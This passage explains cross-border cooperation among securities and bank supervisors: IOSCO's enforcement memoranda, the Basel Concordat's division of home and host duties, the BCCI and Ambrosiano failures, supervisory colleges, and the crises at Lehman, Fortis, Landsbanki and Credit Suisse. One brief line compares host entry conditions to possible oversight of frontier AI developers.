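Signatories have to keep their questionnaire answers up to date on a members-only website. If its country passes a new secrecy law, a signatory should therefore disclose the change itself. Any signatory can also complain to the Monitoring Group if it thinks another has become less willing or able to help.

The Monitoring Group can recommend several measures:

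- giving the signatory a period of time to comply
- a full peer review, in which other regulators examine its conduct
- public notice that it isn't complying
- suspension from the MMoU
- termination of its participation

These options do not have to be used in a fixed order. The three chairs who admit new signatories decide what to do, after giving the signatory notice and a chance to respond. The signatory can ask the Board to review their decision. A regulator that IOSCO removes must continue to protect the confidential information it has received.

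For more than twenty years these rules contained few time limits. In May 2024 the Board approved a Compliance Handbook, which took effect that October and sets timeframes for each stage. It also created a Compliance Triage Group to sort complaints and make the first decisions. IOSCO says the Handbook will make the process efficient, fair and transparent, but two years is a short time in which to judge whether it has.

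IOSCO appears never to have publicly suspended or removed a signatory. Its account of compliance work in 2024 describes new procedures and training but names no regulator that faced any of the measures. IOSCO may well have used the milder measures privately, since signatories must keep their consultations confidential. A regulator might respond to a private warning from its peers because it wants to avoid a public one.

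The most severe penalties would also hurt the other signatories. If IOSCO removed a country, regulators elsewhere could no longer use the MMoU to obtain evidence there. The threat is most believable against a regulator that already gives almost no help, because the others would have little to lose.

### The enhanced agreement

As markets and fraud changed after 2002, investigators needed different evidence. IOSCO's *Enhanced Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding Concerning Consultation and Cooperation* (2016), the EMMoU, requires signatories to have further powers and has been open for applications since April 2017. IOSCO screens applicants in much the same way as for the MMoU, which a regulator must sign before the EMMoU or at the same time.

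The new powers are narrower than their names suggest, as IOSCO's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the EMMoU explain:

- **Audit papers.** A signatory can obtain an auditor's working papers and communications about a company's accounts.
- **Compelled attendance.** It can penalise a witness who fails to appear for an interview. It doesn't need the power to punish one who appears and refuses to answer.
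- **Asset freezes.** It can freeze money or property for a foreign regulator if its law permits. Otherwise it need only share what it knows about the assets and help the other regulator use local procedures.
- **Internet and telephone records.** It can obtain existing records that show who held an account, how they paid and when they connected or called. The content of messages held by communications companies is not covered, and those companies don't have to keep records for any minimum period.

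A signatory with the last of these powers can also obtain recordings that brokers and other regulated firms keep of their own calls. Regulators with all the powers join a list called Appendix A.1. Regulators that lack the powers to obtain telephone and internet records and recorded calls can still join a second list, Appendix A.2, and IOSCO can move a signatory down to A.2 if it loses those powers.

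The EMMoU also addresses slow replies. A requested authority must acknowledge a request within seven working days and, if asked for a progress report, provide one within another seven. The EMMoU still sets no deadline for the evidence itself. It also gives signatories slightly more room to refuse than the MMoU does, because they may cite "public or national interest", while the MMoU requires the national interest to be "essential".

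Fewer than a quarter of the MMoU's signatories have also signed the Enhanced MMoU. Malaysia, Kenya and Spain signed it in May 2025, bringing the total to 30, according to Securities Commission Malaysia's *SC Signs IOSCO’s Enhanced Multilateral MOU for Greater Cross-Border Assistance*. *IOSCO EMMOU*, a list that Hong Kong's SFC updated in December, has 29 entries (20 in Appendix A.1 and nine in A.2) but may be missing one.

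The United States, Singapore and Hong Kong are among the large financial centres on the SFC's list. Britain, Switzerland, Australia and South Korea appear only in Appendix A.2. Spain is the only EU member on either list, and Japan and mainland China are on neither. Mainland China's absence matters particularly for the SEC, which had trouble obtaining Chinese audit papers.

IOSCO was disappointed by how slowly eligible members were applying and set up a working group to find out why. Its annual report for 2024 credits the group's work with increasing applications but doesn't explain the delay. Only 32 jurisdictions had applied by the end of that year, so rejections by IOSCO can't be the main cause.

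Part of the explanation is probably that the powers are hard to get. The power to obtain telephone and internet records often belongs to the police or the courts, and a legislature may not want securities officials to have it. A regulator can obtain the records through another body, but it must show that this body will act quickly, keep the request confidential and not reassess the merits of the foreign investigation. Many courts and prosecutors would be reluctant to promise that.

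Regulators also have much weaker incentives to join the EMMoU than they had to join the MMoU. IOSCO has set no deadline, imposes no penalty for staying out, and keeps no list of regulators committed to joining. The MMoU continues for as long as anyone wants to use it. A regulator outside the EMMoU may even benefit from the new powers, because a member of both agreements can choose to use them when answering an ordinary MMoU request.

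Eight years after IOSCO adopted the MMoU, 67 jurisdictions had qualified to sign it, whereas the EMMoU had 30 signatories eight years after it opened. The harder powers that the EMMoU requires must account for some of that difference. But the MMoU had only 27 signatories in 2005, before IOSCO set a deadline, which suggests that the screening changed few laws until failing it had consequences for members.

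## How home and host supervisors divide responsibility for a global bank

Bank supervisors need information for as long as a bank is open, not only when they suspect an offence, so they have agreed in advance who watches each part of an international bank. The home supervisor watches the whole group, each host supervisor watches the offices in its own country, and they warn each other of serious problems. The Basel Committee developed this division from 1975 onwards, usually after a bank had failed in a way the existing rules didn't cover.

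### Herstatt and the first Concordat

In June 1974 the German authorities closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a Cologne bank that had lost heavily on foreign exchange. The banking day was over in Germany but had only begun in New York, and several banks that had already paid Herstatt in marks never received the dollars they were owed. The German decision to close a medium-sized bank had caused losses abroad within hours.

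Later that year the central bank governors of the Group of Ten industrial countries set up a committee of supervisors to deal with such problems. The Basel Committee's *Report on the supervision of banks' foreign establishments* (1975) became known as the Concordat. It recommended who should supervise a bank's offices abroad, and asked supervisors to exchange information directly and to let one another inspect those offices. The Committee didn't publish the Concordat for more than five years, according to *International Banking* (1994), a study by GAO, the United States Congress's audit agency.

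### Branches and subsidiaries

The division of responsibility depends on the legal form of the foreign office. A branch is legally part of the parent bank, while a subsidiary is a separate company that the parent wholly or mostly owns.

Suppose a bank from the fictional country of Arden opens for business in Belmar. If it opens a branch, a customer who deposits money there has a claim on the Arden bank itself. If it sets up a subsidiary, the claim is on a Belmar company, and the parent usually has no legal duty to pay if that company runs out of money.

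The Basel Committee also distinguished between solvency and liquidity. A bank is solvent if its assets are worth more than its debts, and liquid if it has enough cash to pay those debts as they fall due. The Committee's *Principles for the Supervision of Banks' Foreign Establishments* (1983), which replaced the first Concordat, divides responsibility between home and host supervisors as follows.

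| | Branch | Subsidiary | Joint venture of several banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvency | Mainly the home supervisor | Home and host together | Mainly the country of incorporation |
| Liquidity | Mainly the host supervisor | Mainly the host supervisor | Mainly the country of incorporation |
| Foreign exchange | Home and host together | Home and host together | Home and host together |

The home supervisor takes the lead on a branch's solvency because a branch can't be insolvent while the bank it belongs to is sound. The host takes the lead on liquidity because it knows the local money market. The home supervisor also has to monitor the branch's liquidity, since head office often controls the cash.

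A subsidiary has its own capital, so the host can judge its solvency separately. In 1975 the Committee made hosts mainly responsible for supervising subsidiaries' solvency, but in 1983 it made this a joint responsibility of home and host. A parent bank may feel obliged to rescue a failing subsidiary to protect its own reputation, and some parents write "comfort letters" that promise support without quite guaranteeing it. The home supervisor needs to know about such promises to judge the parent.

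National insolvency laws complicate this division of responsibility because they treat a failed bank's foreign branches differently. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Basel Committee, has described how the United States treats the American branch of a failed foreign bank partly as if it were a separate company. The American liquidator gathers the branch's assets, along with anything else the bank owns in the country, and uses them to pay that branch's creditors. Luxembourg and Britain treat the bank and all its branches as one entity. A depositor's chances of repayment can therefore depend on where the branch was.

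### Banco Ambrosiano and consolidated supervision

Banco Ambrosiano, a large bank in Milan, collapsed in 1982. It had borrowed heavily abroad through a Luxembourg holding company, which the authorities there didn't supervise because they didn't class it as a bank. The Italian authorities protected the depositors in Milan but refused to cover the holding company's debts.

The revised Concordat of the following year covers the same problem, though it doesn't mention Ambrosiano. It warns of foreign offices that the home supervisor regards as banks and the host does not, and of holding companies in the middle of a group. The home supervisor has to find out whether the host can supervise such an office. If the host can't, the home supervisor should extend its own supervision as far as practicable or discourage the bank from keeping the office open.

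The main addition was consolidated supervision, in which one authority, normally the home supervisor, assesses the risks and capital of a whole banking group, including its foreign branches and subsidiaries. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory colleges* (2026) defines it as covering all of a bank's risks "wherever they are booked", and the definition includes affiliates that aren't banks.

A simplified example shows what a supervisor can miss without it. Suppose every bank must have capital worth at least 8% of its loans, roughly the minimum the Committee agreed in 1988. An Arden bank has $800 million of capital and lends $10 billion, so it meets the minimum exactly. It then puts $300 million of that capital into a Belmar subsidiary, which lends $3.75 billion and also meets the minimum. If each supervisor looks only at the bank in its own country and ignores the link between them, neither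 sees a problem. But both banks have counted the same $300 million, so the group has only $800 million of capital for $13.75 billion of loans, or 5.8%.

The host still has duties under consolidated supervision. Consolidated figures can hide a local shortage, since spare cash in Arden may not reach Belmar in time to pay depositors there. The 1983 text therefore calls for both supervisors to keep examining individual offices as well. It also acknowledges that bank secrecy laws in some countries might keep the home supervisor from getting the information it needs.

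### A bank without a real home

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) grew rapidly from 1972, mainly by serving developing countries. A holding company in Luxembourg owned its two main banks, BCCI SA in Luxembourg and BCCI Overseas in the Cayman Islands. Anthony Nelson, a British Treasury minister, told the House of Commons that BCCI SA had 47 branches in 13 countries, including Britain, and BCCI Overseas had 63 in 28 countries (Hansard, 1992). He said the holding company's other subsidiaries and affiliates ran another 255 offices.

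Under the Concordat, Luxembourg was the home supervisor of BCCI SA and of the group. But BCCI did hardly any business there, and the Luxembourg authority later testified that 98% of the group's activities were outside its jurisdiction. The Cayman authorities were responsible for the solvency of BCCI Overseas, whose branches answered to supervisors on four continents. The Bank of England, which then supervised British banks, could monitor the London branches, where BCCI did much of its business, but their solvency was mainly Luxembourg's responsibility because they were branches of a Luxembourg bank.

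BCCI used these divisions to hide its condition. It could move a transaction from one subsidiary's accounts to those of a unit in another country, where the first subsidiary's supervisor could not see it. No single audit firm examined the group worldwide until its last years, when Price Waterhouse did.

The supervisors knew about the problem years before the collapse. In 1985 the Luxembourg authority told the others that it couldn't in practice supervise the whole group, and suggested that BCCI incorporate its British business separately so that the Bank of England could take the lead. No authority accepted that role. Instead, the supervisors formed a college to share information, which first met in June 1988. In June 1991 a Price Waterhouse report revealed a vast fraud, and the Bank of England and supervisors elsewhere shut BCCI down the following month.

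By 1976, New York's banking regulators had turned down BCCI's attempts to open in the state because it had no suitable main supervisor. Nobody was in a position to look for fraud, and the regulators could refuse BCCI on that basis without proving any. Their refusal did not keep BCCI out of the United States. The Federal Reserve later accused it of secretly and illegally acquiring American banks.

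Lord Justice Bingham, an English judge, investigated the British authorities' conduct in his *Inquiry into the Supervision of the Bank of Credit and Commerce* (1992). According to the Chancellor of the Exchequer's summary (Hansard, 1992), Bingham concluded that the Bank of England had been slow to impose suitable supervision, had relied for too long on Luxembourg to lead, and should have followed up warnings more vigorously. But he found no bad faith or cover-up, and he thought the auditors and majority shareholders should have told the Bank of England more.

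Bingham also considered whether the Bank should have licensed BCCI when a new banking law took effect in 1979. The law allowed the Bank to rely heavily on a foreign bank's home supervisor, and nobody had yet produced concrete evidence of malpractice. But Bingham concluded that the Bank was "not only entitled but obliged" to refuse a licence if a group's structure prevented the Bank from seeing how the group did business.

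Members of Parliament disagreed about how much earlier action would have helped. Nelson argued that people lose money whenever a bank closes, and that more people might have lost money if BCCI had closed earlier, when it was larger. Its gross assets had fallen from as much as $23.5 billion to $16 billion by the time it closed. Terence Higgins responded that losses would have been far smaller if the authorities had insisted on a single lead regulator and refused BCCI a special arrangement. Nelson called this an important point but said foresight was far harder than hindsight. His argument about the bank's size is reasonable for its last few years, but it doesn't apply to Bingham's criticism about 1979, before much of BCCI's growth.

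Bingham thought the most important lesson was that the law should ban group structures that prevent supervisors from seeing clearly how a bank does business. The British government promised explicit powers to refuse or revoke a licence on those grounds. Under the 1983 Concordat, home supervisors were already supposed to watch the whole group and hosts were supposed to restrict badly supervised banks, so GAO thought the problem was how supervisors had applied it. That seems right, but the Concordat also had a weakness, because it gave the leading role to the country where a bank was incorporated, and BCCI had chosen where to incorporate.

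### The Minimum Standards of 1992

A year after BCCI closed, the Committee turned its main principles into four rules that members expected one another to follow. The Basle Committee's *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups and Their* (1992) can be summarised as follows:

1. Every international bank should have a home supervisor that is capable of consolidated supervision.
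2. A bank should obtain the consent of both its home and host supervisors before opening an office abroad.
3. Home supervisors should have the right to gather information from their banks' foreign offices.
4. A host that finds any of these standards unmet may restrict the bank or keep it out.

The first standard requires "practical capability" as well as legal responsibility, so Luxembourg's position as BCCI's formal home supervisor would no longer have been enough. A home supervisor must receive figures for the whole group and check that they are reliable. It must also be able to stop its banks from opening in particular countries and prevent corporate structures that obstruct supervision.

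Under the second standard, the home supervisor decides first whether to approve a new office, and its consent takes effect only once the host has agreed too. Both should check whether the Concordat's usual division of duties suits the office. If a Luxembourg bank planned to run most of its business from London, for example, either supervisor could propose that the British supervisor take the lead. If neither proposes a change, the Committee treats both as having accepted the usual division, so neither can later claim that it never accepted its duties.

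The fourth standard provides a sanction in place of supranational power, and it works because each host controls entry to its own market. If several large hosts refuse a country's banks, those banks have a strong reason to press their government for change. The sanction falls on the bank, even though the fault lies with its supervisor. A host could set the same condition for a frontier AI developer only if the developer had a home supervisor whose work the host could judge.

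The host doesn't have to refuse the bank. If the home supervisor is actively working towards the standards, the host should take that into account. If not, the host can still admit the bank with restrictions, provided it fully supervises the local offices itself. For banks already in the country, the IMF's *Managing Risks to the International Banking System* (1996) mentions setting deadlines for improvement and requiring foreign branches to restructure.

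Zagaris (1992), in *Basle Committee on Banking Supervision Issues New Standards for International Bank*, expected the pressure to fall mainly on small jurisdictions that didn't meet the standards. A law journal article, *Basle Committee minimum standards* (1992), argued that the standards did not significantly improve regulation and left gaps that banks could exploit. The Committee added little to the Concordat's recommendations, but it made refusal the expected response to poor home supervision, which gave a cautious host some protection against charges of discrimination.

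Officials told GAO that supervisors had agreed to limit the foreign expansion of at least one "other BCCI." The officials named neither the bank nor its home country, so outsiders can't check whether the limits worked. Still, the example suggests that supervisors were willing to act together against a bank without an order from any international body.

### How a host judges another supervisor

To use the sanction fairly, a host has to assess another country's supervisors, often with little information about how they work. In 1996 a group from the Basel Committee and offshore financial centres produced a checklist to help. The Basle Committee's *The Supervision of Cross-Border Banking* (1996) suggests that the host ask whether the home supervisor:

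- regularly receives financial information on the whole group and on its important parts, and can verify it
- can see dealings between companies within the group
- can forbid structures that deliberately obstruct supervision
- sets adequate standards for capital, lending and liquidity
- can examine offices abroad and has dealt effectively with past problems.

Hong Kong's *Proposed Criteria for Assessing the Home Supervisor's Capabilities* begin with the home supervisor's legal powers, including any power to share information with host supervisors and to stop its banks from opening in particular places.

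Two hosts can use the same checklist and reach different conclusions, because a host with few examiners has to rely more on the home supervisor and may reasonably refuse a bank that a better-equipped host would accept. A single worldwide assessment would save each host from doing its own, but the Basel Committee didn't want to appear to endorse any country's supervision. If a bank from an approved country had then failed, the Committee might have shared the blame. IOSCO's members were willing to judge one another's laws as a condition of joining the MMoU, but bank supervisors also had to judge the quality of one another's supervision, which is harder to do from documents.

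The 1996 group also looked at structures that could still escape supervision. One was the "shell branch", which is licensed in one country but run by staff in another. If the bank's home is in a third country, each of the three supervisors may assume that another is watching. The group wanted the licensing authority to contact the other two before approving the branch. It also worried about pairs of banks in different countries that have the same owner. Neither bank owns the other, so no supervisor sees both, and the owner can move money between them when one gets into trouble. The group suggested forcing such owners to change the structure if necessary.

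### Inspecting an office abroad

A home supervisor can collect figures from head office, but somebody has to check that the figures from foreign offices are true. BCCI was one warning, and Banca Nazionale del Lavoro, a large Italian bank, was another. Staff at its Atlanta office allegedly arranged up to $4 billion of unauthorised financing for Iraq. According to GAO, they kept a secret second set of books and deceived both head office and the auditors.

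Since a home supervisor's examiners have no official powers abroad, the 1996 report proposes a routine that respects the host's authority. If Arden's supervisor wanted to inspect an Arden bank's branch in Belmar, it would:

1. tell Belmar's supervisor which branch it wants to visit, why, and what it wants to examine
2. promise to use the information only for supervision and, as far as its law allows, not to pass it on without Belmar's consent
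3. learn from Belmar which records are normally restricted, such as customers' names, and explain any exceptions it needs
4. carry out the inspection, with Belmar's officials present if they wish.

Belmar may stop the visit if it believes the real purpose is something other than supervision, such as finding out which of Arden's citizens hold untaxed money in Belmar. If Belmar's law forbids foreign inspections, Belmar's own supervisor or an external auditor can examine the branch on Arden's behalf. Arden then has to trust someone else's work. The report accepts that this is often good enough, though a home supervisor will want to verify some things for itself.

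Inspections can also fail. Federal and state examiners visited the Atlanta office, but its staff allegedly lied to them and kept the secret books elsewhere. Visits are still useful because examiners can compare local records with head office's reports, but they work best when examiners already know what to look for.

The Basel Committee has since written these duties into its Core Principles, the general standards for bank supervision, last revised in 2024. Better Regulation's *Principle 12* (2024) gives the text on consolidated supervision in force since April 2024, and lists the 1983 Concordat and the 1996 report among its reference documents. Under Principle 3, supervisors should have arrangements for cooperating with foreign supervisors while protecting confidential information. Under Principle 13, home and host supervisors share information about a group, and the host holds a foreign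 bank's local operations to the same standards as domestic banks. The home supervisor should have access to the group's local offices and should tell the host before visiting them.

### The American entry test

The United States wrote the host's power to refuse entry into law in December 1991, several months before the Committee issued its Minimum Standards. GAO's *International Banking* had found in 1986 that American agencies gave limited attention to how well foreign supervisors watched the banks that applied to open offices. The Foreign Bank Supervision Enhancement Act now required the Federal Reserve Board to approve each new branch, even when a state issued the licence. The Board could approve a branch only if the bank was subject to comprehensive, consolidated supervision at home.

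Suppose a bank from Belmar wants to open a branch in New York. The bank makes the application, but much of it concerns Belmar's supervisor. Under the Federal Reserve's rules, the Board considers whether that supervisor:

- makes sure the bank has adequate procedures to monitor and control its activities worldwide
- obtains regular examination reports, audit reports or similar information on the bank's foreign offices and subsidiaries
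- obtains information on the bank's dealings with its affiliates
- receives worldwide consolidated accounts, or something equivalent
- assesses the bank's capital and risks on a worldwide basis.

The Board also considers whether Belmar's supervisor has consented to the branch and whether the bank will give the Board information about its operations elsewhere. If Belmar's law stopped the bank from sharing that information, the Board could refuse the branch on that ground even if Belmar's supervisor were excellent. To solve these problems, the bank has to persuade its supervisor to document its methods or its government to change the law.

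BCCI would almost certainly have failed this test, since its home supervisor had admitted that it couldn't oversee the group. The test was stricter than the Minimum Standards, which allow a host to admit a poorly supervised bank and supervise the local offices itself. Congress relaxed the test in 1996 so that the Board could approve a bank whose home country was still working towards consolidated supervision. This made the test a better incentive for reform, because a country's banks could be approved before it had finished its reforms.

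The Act probably had more influence than a similar law in a small country would have. Foreign banks held about $867 billion of assets in the United States at the end of 1992, or 22% of the country's banking assets, so few large banks could reasonably stay out of the US market. GAO thought the Act could be a model for other countries, but the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank supervisor, thought it was too soon to say.

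### Requiring a local subsidiary

A host that doubts the home supervisor, or wants more control, can require a foreign bank to operate through a locally incorporated subsidiary. The host then supervises a company with its own board, accounts and capital, and can often stop it from sending money to its parent. The 1991 Act required foreign banks that wanted to start taking small insured deposits in the United States to set up an American subsidiary to do so.

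Using a subsidiary instead of a branch mostly reduces the bank's flexibility. Suppose the Arden bank now has $8 billion of capital and wants to lend $10 billion in Belmar. A branch can rely on the whole bank's capital, though some hosts require branches to keep a minimum investment locally. A subsidiary would need $800 million of its own under the 8% rule. The group may not need more capital in total than it would with a branch, because the Belmar loans count towards its worldwide total either way. But if the bank suffers losses in Arden, it may not be able to bring the $800 million home.

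The subsidiary's capital also limits how much it can lend to one borrower. If both countries cap such loans at 25% of a bank's capital, a branch could lend up to $2 billion to one Belmar company, while the subsidiary could lend only $200 million. The subsidiary also needs its own cash reserve. Toronto Centre's *Cross Border Supervision of Capital and Liquidity Adequacy*, a guide for supervisors, says supervisors need to consider these standards for the local company as well as for the group. A bank with subsidiaries in 20 countries may therefore hold 20 separate reserves, though it is unlikely to need them all at once.

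The protection from local incorporation is also incomplete. BCCI's Hong Kong business was a locally incorporated subsidiary, so Hong Kong's authorities supervised a separate company with its own capital. Provisional liquidators still took charge of it on 17 July 1991, Hong Kong's Commissioner of Banking reported to the governor. Supervisors had closed the main BCCI banks less than two weeks earlier. Local incorporation can keep a subsidiary's capital in the country, but customers of a bank that shares its failed parent's name may withdraw their money before they know whether that capital is intact.

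## How supervisory colleges share information and where they have failed

Because home and host supervisors divide their duties, each sees only part of an international bank. They share what they know in a supervisory college, a standing group of that bank's supervisors. BCCI had a college by 1988, but they became standard only after the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, when the G20 governments called for one at every major international bank. The Basel Committee's *Progress report on the implementation of principles for effective supervisory colleges* (2015) lists colleges for 68 banking groups from 20 countries. Only two of the banks that regulators class as systemically important worldwide had none, and one of them, Wells Fargo, did little business outside the United States.

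The Basel Committee defines a supervisory college as a set of ongoing relationships among supervisors, so an email between two members is as much a part of it as a meeting. Colleges don't generally make decisions, and every member keeps its own legal duties.

### Who gets a seat

The home supervisor designs the college, chooses its members and coordinates its work. For a large bank, it often creates both a core college of the few supervisors responsible for the most important parts of the group and a wider or "universal" college that includes many of the other hosts. The core colleges that supervisors described to the Committee for its 2015 report had three to ten members.

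The structure of colleges varies widely. One bank had a core college with six host countries, two wider groups and a regional college led by a prominent host. Another had a single college of 38 supervisors and no core. Britain's supervisor runs the main college for HSBC, which has its head office there, but the Hong Kong Monetary Authority set up a regional college for the group's large Hong Kong subsidiary.

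Home and host supervisors have often disagreed about who should belong to a college. A home supervisor wants to hear from the countries where the bank has most of its assets, but the bank may also be very important to a small country that holds few of them. Beck (2025) gives the example of the Italian bank UniCredit in Bosnia and Herzegovina. In 2017 UniCredit had 24% of the Bosnian market, but its subsidiary there made up only 0.4% of the group's balance sheet. A home supervisor that ranked hosts by their share of the group's assets would put Bosnia near the bottom, although the bank's failure could do serious damage there.

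The Committee now encourages home supervisors to consider a bank's importance in each host country when deciding whom to invite, and to explain their reasons to any excluded host that asks. They can't simply invite every host, because supervisors share less in a large meeting. Some hosts have turned down invitations because of the cost. The Vienna Initiative, a forum for banks and public authorities in emerging Europe, has pointed out that some host supervisors are not represented in colleges, and that a college's actions can affect countries outside it.

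### A college's working year

Suppose Arden's largest bank has big subsidiaries in Belmar and Calder and a small branch in Dunmore. Arden's supervisor, as the home supervisor, puts the supervisors from Belmar and Calder in the core college and invites Dunmore's supervisor to the wider one. The Committee expects the core colleges of the largest banks to meet in person at least once a year.

A few months before the meeting, Arden asks the hosts what worries them and circulates an agenda, the bank's presentations and a common set of questions. Belmar and Calder send assessments of their local subsidiaries. Each host needs the agenda early enough to send the right person. A senior official may not know enough about the bank's computer models, while a specialist may not be able to commit the agency to further work.

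The meeting itself usually takes one or two days. Arden presents its view of the whole group, and the hosts describe the bank's operations in their own countries. The Committee suggests that members consider exchanging:

- the main findings of their inspections and their plans for the coming year
- the bank's accounts, capital and liquidity, and the results of stress tests, which estimate its losses in a severe downturn
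- any action they have taken against the bank that could significantly affect its operations
- their opinions of its managers' attitude to risk and its controls against money laundering
- important reports by internal and external auditors.

Core members of a supervisory college see more information than the other members. According to the Basel Committee's *Progress report on the implementation of principles for effective supervisory colleges* (2017), home supervisors generally discussed their detailed risk assessments in core colleges and less often in wider ones. Supervisors seldom shared information about pay in either kind.

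After the meeting, Arden should send the main conclusions to all the hosts, including those that did not attend. One home supervisor holds breakfast briefings to tell interested members of the wider college what the core college discussed. Between meetings, members can use calls, newsletters and a secure website. The Committee wants members to report serious problems as they arise.

### Assessing risk together

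In the simplest form of joint risk assessment, the home supervisor shares its view of the group, asks each host to assess the local business, and revises its view based on their answers. For example, Arden might believe that head office limits lending to property developers. If Belmar reports that the local subsidiary routinely exceeds the limit, Arden learns about a weakness in the whole group's controls that head office's reports did not show.

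Members can also work on a single topic over several meetings. The Basel Committee's 2015 report describes a home supervisor that sent core members questions about the bank's internal auditors in their countries. At the meeting, the bank's chief auditor presented and answered questions, and the supervisors then discussed the matter alone. The home supervisor circulated revised questions for the following meeting. Further work was optional, but hosts that did it could draw on what they had heard from head office and from one another.

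Joint inspections go further, though for the largest banks they usually involve only two supervisors. In at least one case, supervisors from three countries jointly reviewed a large global firm. Supervisors can divide the work, but none can hand over its legal responsibility to another.

### Agreements between members

College members usually rely on memoranda of understanding to keep shared information confidential. Most of these memoranda are bilateral, and in 2015 the Committee found almost none that covered a whole college outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Some pairs of members may therefore have no memorandum between them, but they can sign a confidentiality agreement written for that college alone.

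The Basel Committee gives three tests for whether a supervisor should make a written agreement with a supervisor in another country. The two countries should have enough cross-border business to justify the agreement, the other country's law should protect confidential information equally well, and the other supervisor should be able to keep its promises in practice. That ability depends partly on the supervisor's record and on its country's courts and politics.

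### What the bank learns

The bank knows who the members of its college are. Its executives usually attend part of the meeting, where host supervisors can question senior managers they might otherwise never meet. Some home supervisors schedule this session in the middle of the meeting so that members can prepare for it together and discuss it afterwards.

The college agrees on what to tell the bank, and the home supervisor normally passes this on to head office. One home supervisor gives the bank a summary of the problems that supervisors raised in private and requires it to report how it has fixed them. Other banks hear much less, and many have asked for more feedback. Supervisors have a good reason to withhold some of the discussion, because a bank that learns which supervisor is most worried may try to keep information from that supervisor.

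### Planning for failure

A college mainly discusses a bank that is still operating normally, while a crisis management group plans for a very large bank's failure. The Financial Stability Board called for these groups in its *Key Attributes of Effective Resolution Regimes for Financial Institutions*, a set of standards, first published in 2011, for closing or rescuing failing firms.

| | Supervisory college | Crisis management group |
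|---|---|---|
| Main task | Understanding the bank's risks while it operates normally | Preparing for its failure and coordinating if it comes close to failing |
| Members | Mostly bank supervisors | Supervisors, central banks, finance ministries and the authorities that handle failed banks |
| Main results | A shared view of the bank's risks and plans for further supervision | A plan for the failing bank and an agreement on how the authorities will cooperate |

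The group works with two kinds of plan. In a recovery plan, the bank explains how it would save itself, for example by selling a subsidiary. In a resolution plan, the authorities decide how they would deal with the bank if recovery failed. They might force bondholders to become shareholders, which would give the bank new capital to keep operating. The group also looks for obstacles, such as a computer system in one country that the bank's offices in all the others depend on.

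The home supervisor has to decide when responsibility should pass from the college to the crisis group, which the Basel Committee admits isn't always clear. If it calls the crisis group too early, the news may leak and start a run on the bank, but if it waits too long, host supervisors have little time to protect their own depositors.

Hosts outside the crisis group depend on whatever the home supervisor tells them. In the 2015 report, they complained that little of the group's information reached the wider colleges. The 2017 report described supervisors of small local branches as among the worst placed, because they have few powers over the bank and are seldom members of the crisis group.

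### Binding decisions in the European Union

The European Union adds legal obligations to this voluntary system. EU law requires a bank's home supervisor and the supervisors of its EU subsidiaries to seek a joint decision on how much capital the group and each subsidiary need. After the home supervisor circulates a report on the group's risks, the supervisors have four months to agree. If they can't, the home supervisor sets the requirement for the group, and each subsidiary's supervisor sets the requirement for that subsidiary.

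Before the four months end, any of the supervisors can take the disagreement to the European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency. The EBA first tries to help them reach an agreement. If that fails, it can settle the dispute with a binding decision, and if a supervisor refuses to comply, it can address a decision directly to the bank. It can settle only the kinds of dispute that EU law specifies, and its decisions must not interfere with national governments' control of their budgets. A host supervisor can therefore challenge a home supervisor's view of how much capital a subsidiary needs, but the EBA can't make the home country's taxpayers rescue that subsidiary.

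Supervisors have been slow to use this procedure. In its review of colleges in 2017, the EBA pointed out that authorities had not used every available tool for reaching joint decisions, mediation in particular. They may have settled their differences because they knew the EBA could impose an answer. But officials who expect to work together for years may also avoid taking one another to a higher authority, which would leave some disputes unresolved.

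Colleges outside the EU can copy only part of the EU's approach. Supervisors from outside the EU have often contributed to joint risk assessments and used the EU's templates, but they don't sign the joint decisions. The Basel Committee thought in 2015 that joint decisions on capital were probably unrealistic for countries without a common legal framework.

### What hosts knew in 2008

Lehman Brothers, a New York investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. The American SEC supervised the group, and Britain's Financial Services Authority supervised its main European company, in London. Lehman gathered its companies' spare cash in New York each night and sent out what they needed the next day.

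British officials took part in talks that weekend about selling the group to Barclays, so they knew it was in danger. But the London company could not open on Monday without money from New York, and when that money stopped, it entered administration, a British insolvency procedure. Many of its clients then waited years for their assets. More warning would have helped only if the British authorities had used it to keep enough cash in London.

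The supervisors of Fortis, a Belgian-Dutch group, knew each other well and had long exchanged information, but in 2008 each government still acted to protect its own part of the bank. On 28 September the Belgian, Dutch and Luxembourg governments agreed to put €11.2 billion into the group's banks. The plan broke down within days, and on 3 October the Dutch state bought the group's Dutch businesses for €16.8 billion. A 2010 Basel Committee review of cross-border failures found that the Belgian and Dutch supervisors had assessed the situation differently and had not felt the same urgency.

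In Iceland's case, the host countries' supervisors lacked both information and power. Landsbanki, one of three large Icelandic banks that collapsed in October 2008, took savings online in Britain and the Netherlands under the name Icesave. Because it used branches, Iceland's supervisor was mainly responsible for its solvency. The British authority had been worried since early that year and had pressed Landsbanki to move the deposits into a British subsidiary, but the bank had not done so when it failed.

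Landsbanki opened its Dutch branch only in May 2008, under European rules that gave the Dutch central bank little power to stop it. The central bank's president, Nout Wellink, later accused the Icelandic authorities of lying about their banks' condition. He had his own institution's record to defend, but a college could have protected the Dutch from false information only if another member had independent evidence. When Landsbanki failed, Britain froze its assets under an anti-terrorism law, and the dispute over who should repay the depositors lasted for years.

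Beck cites the remark by Mervyn King, then governor of the Bank of England, that banks are global in life but national in death. Before 2008, supervisors had mostly agreed on how to exchange information about healthy banks, but they had no working agreement on who would bear the losses when a bank failed, and each government relied on its own law and taxpayers.

### Credit Suisse in 2023

By 2023 regulators had introduced most of the post-crisis reforms. Credit Suisse, a large Swiss bank, had a college, a crisis management group and a resolution plan. After customers withdrew large amounts in the autumn of 2022, the Swiss authorities worked with their American and British counterparts, core members of the crisis management group, to prepare for the bank's possible failure. On 19 March 2023 the Swiss government announced that UBS, the bank's larger competitor, would take it over.

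The Financial Stability Board reviewed the case later that year. It found that the members of the core group had cooperated well and that the resolution plan would have been a workable alternative to the takeover. But it wanted better communication with host authorities outside the core group, which had received less information even though Credit Suisse also operated in their markets. Hosts outside core colleges had complained about the same problem in 2015.

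The takeover also surprised investors abroad, because the Swiss authorities wiped out about 16 billion francs of a special type of bond while shareholders still received something. The next day, EU authorities said publicly that in the EU, shareholders would take losses before the holders of such bonds. Swiss authorities had planned with American and British officials, but the Swiss decision still unsettled bond markets elsewhere.

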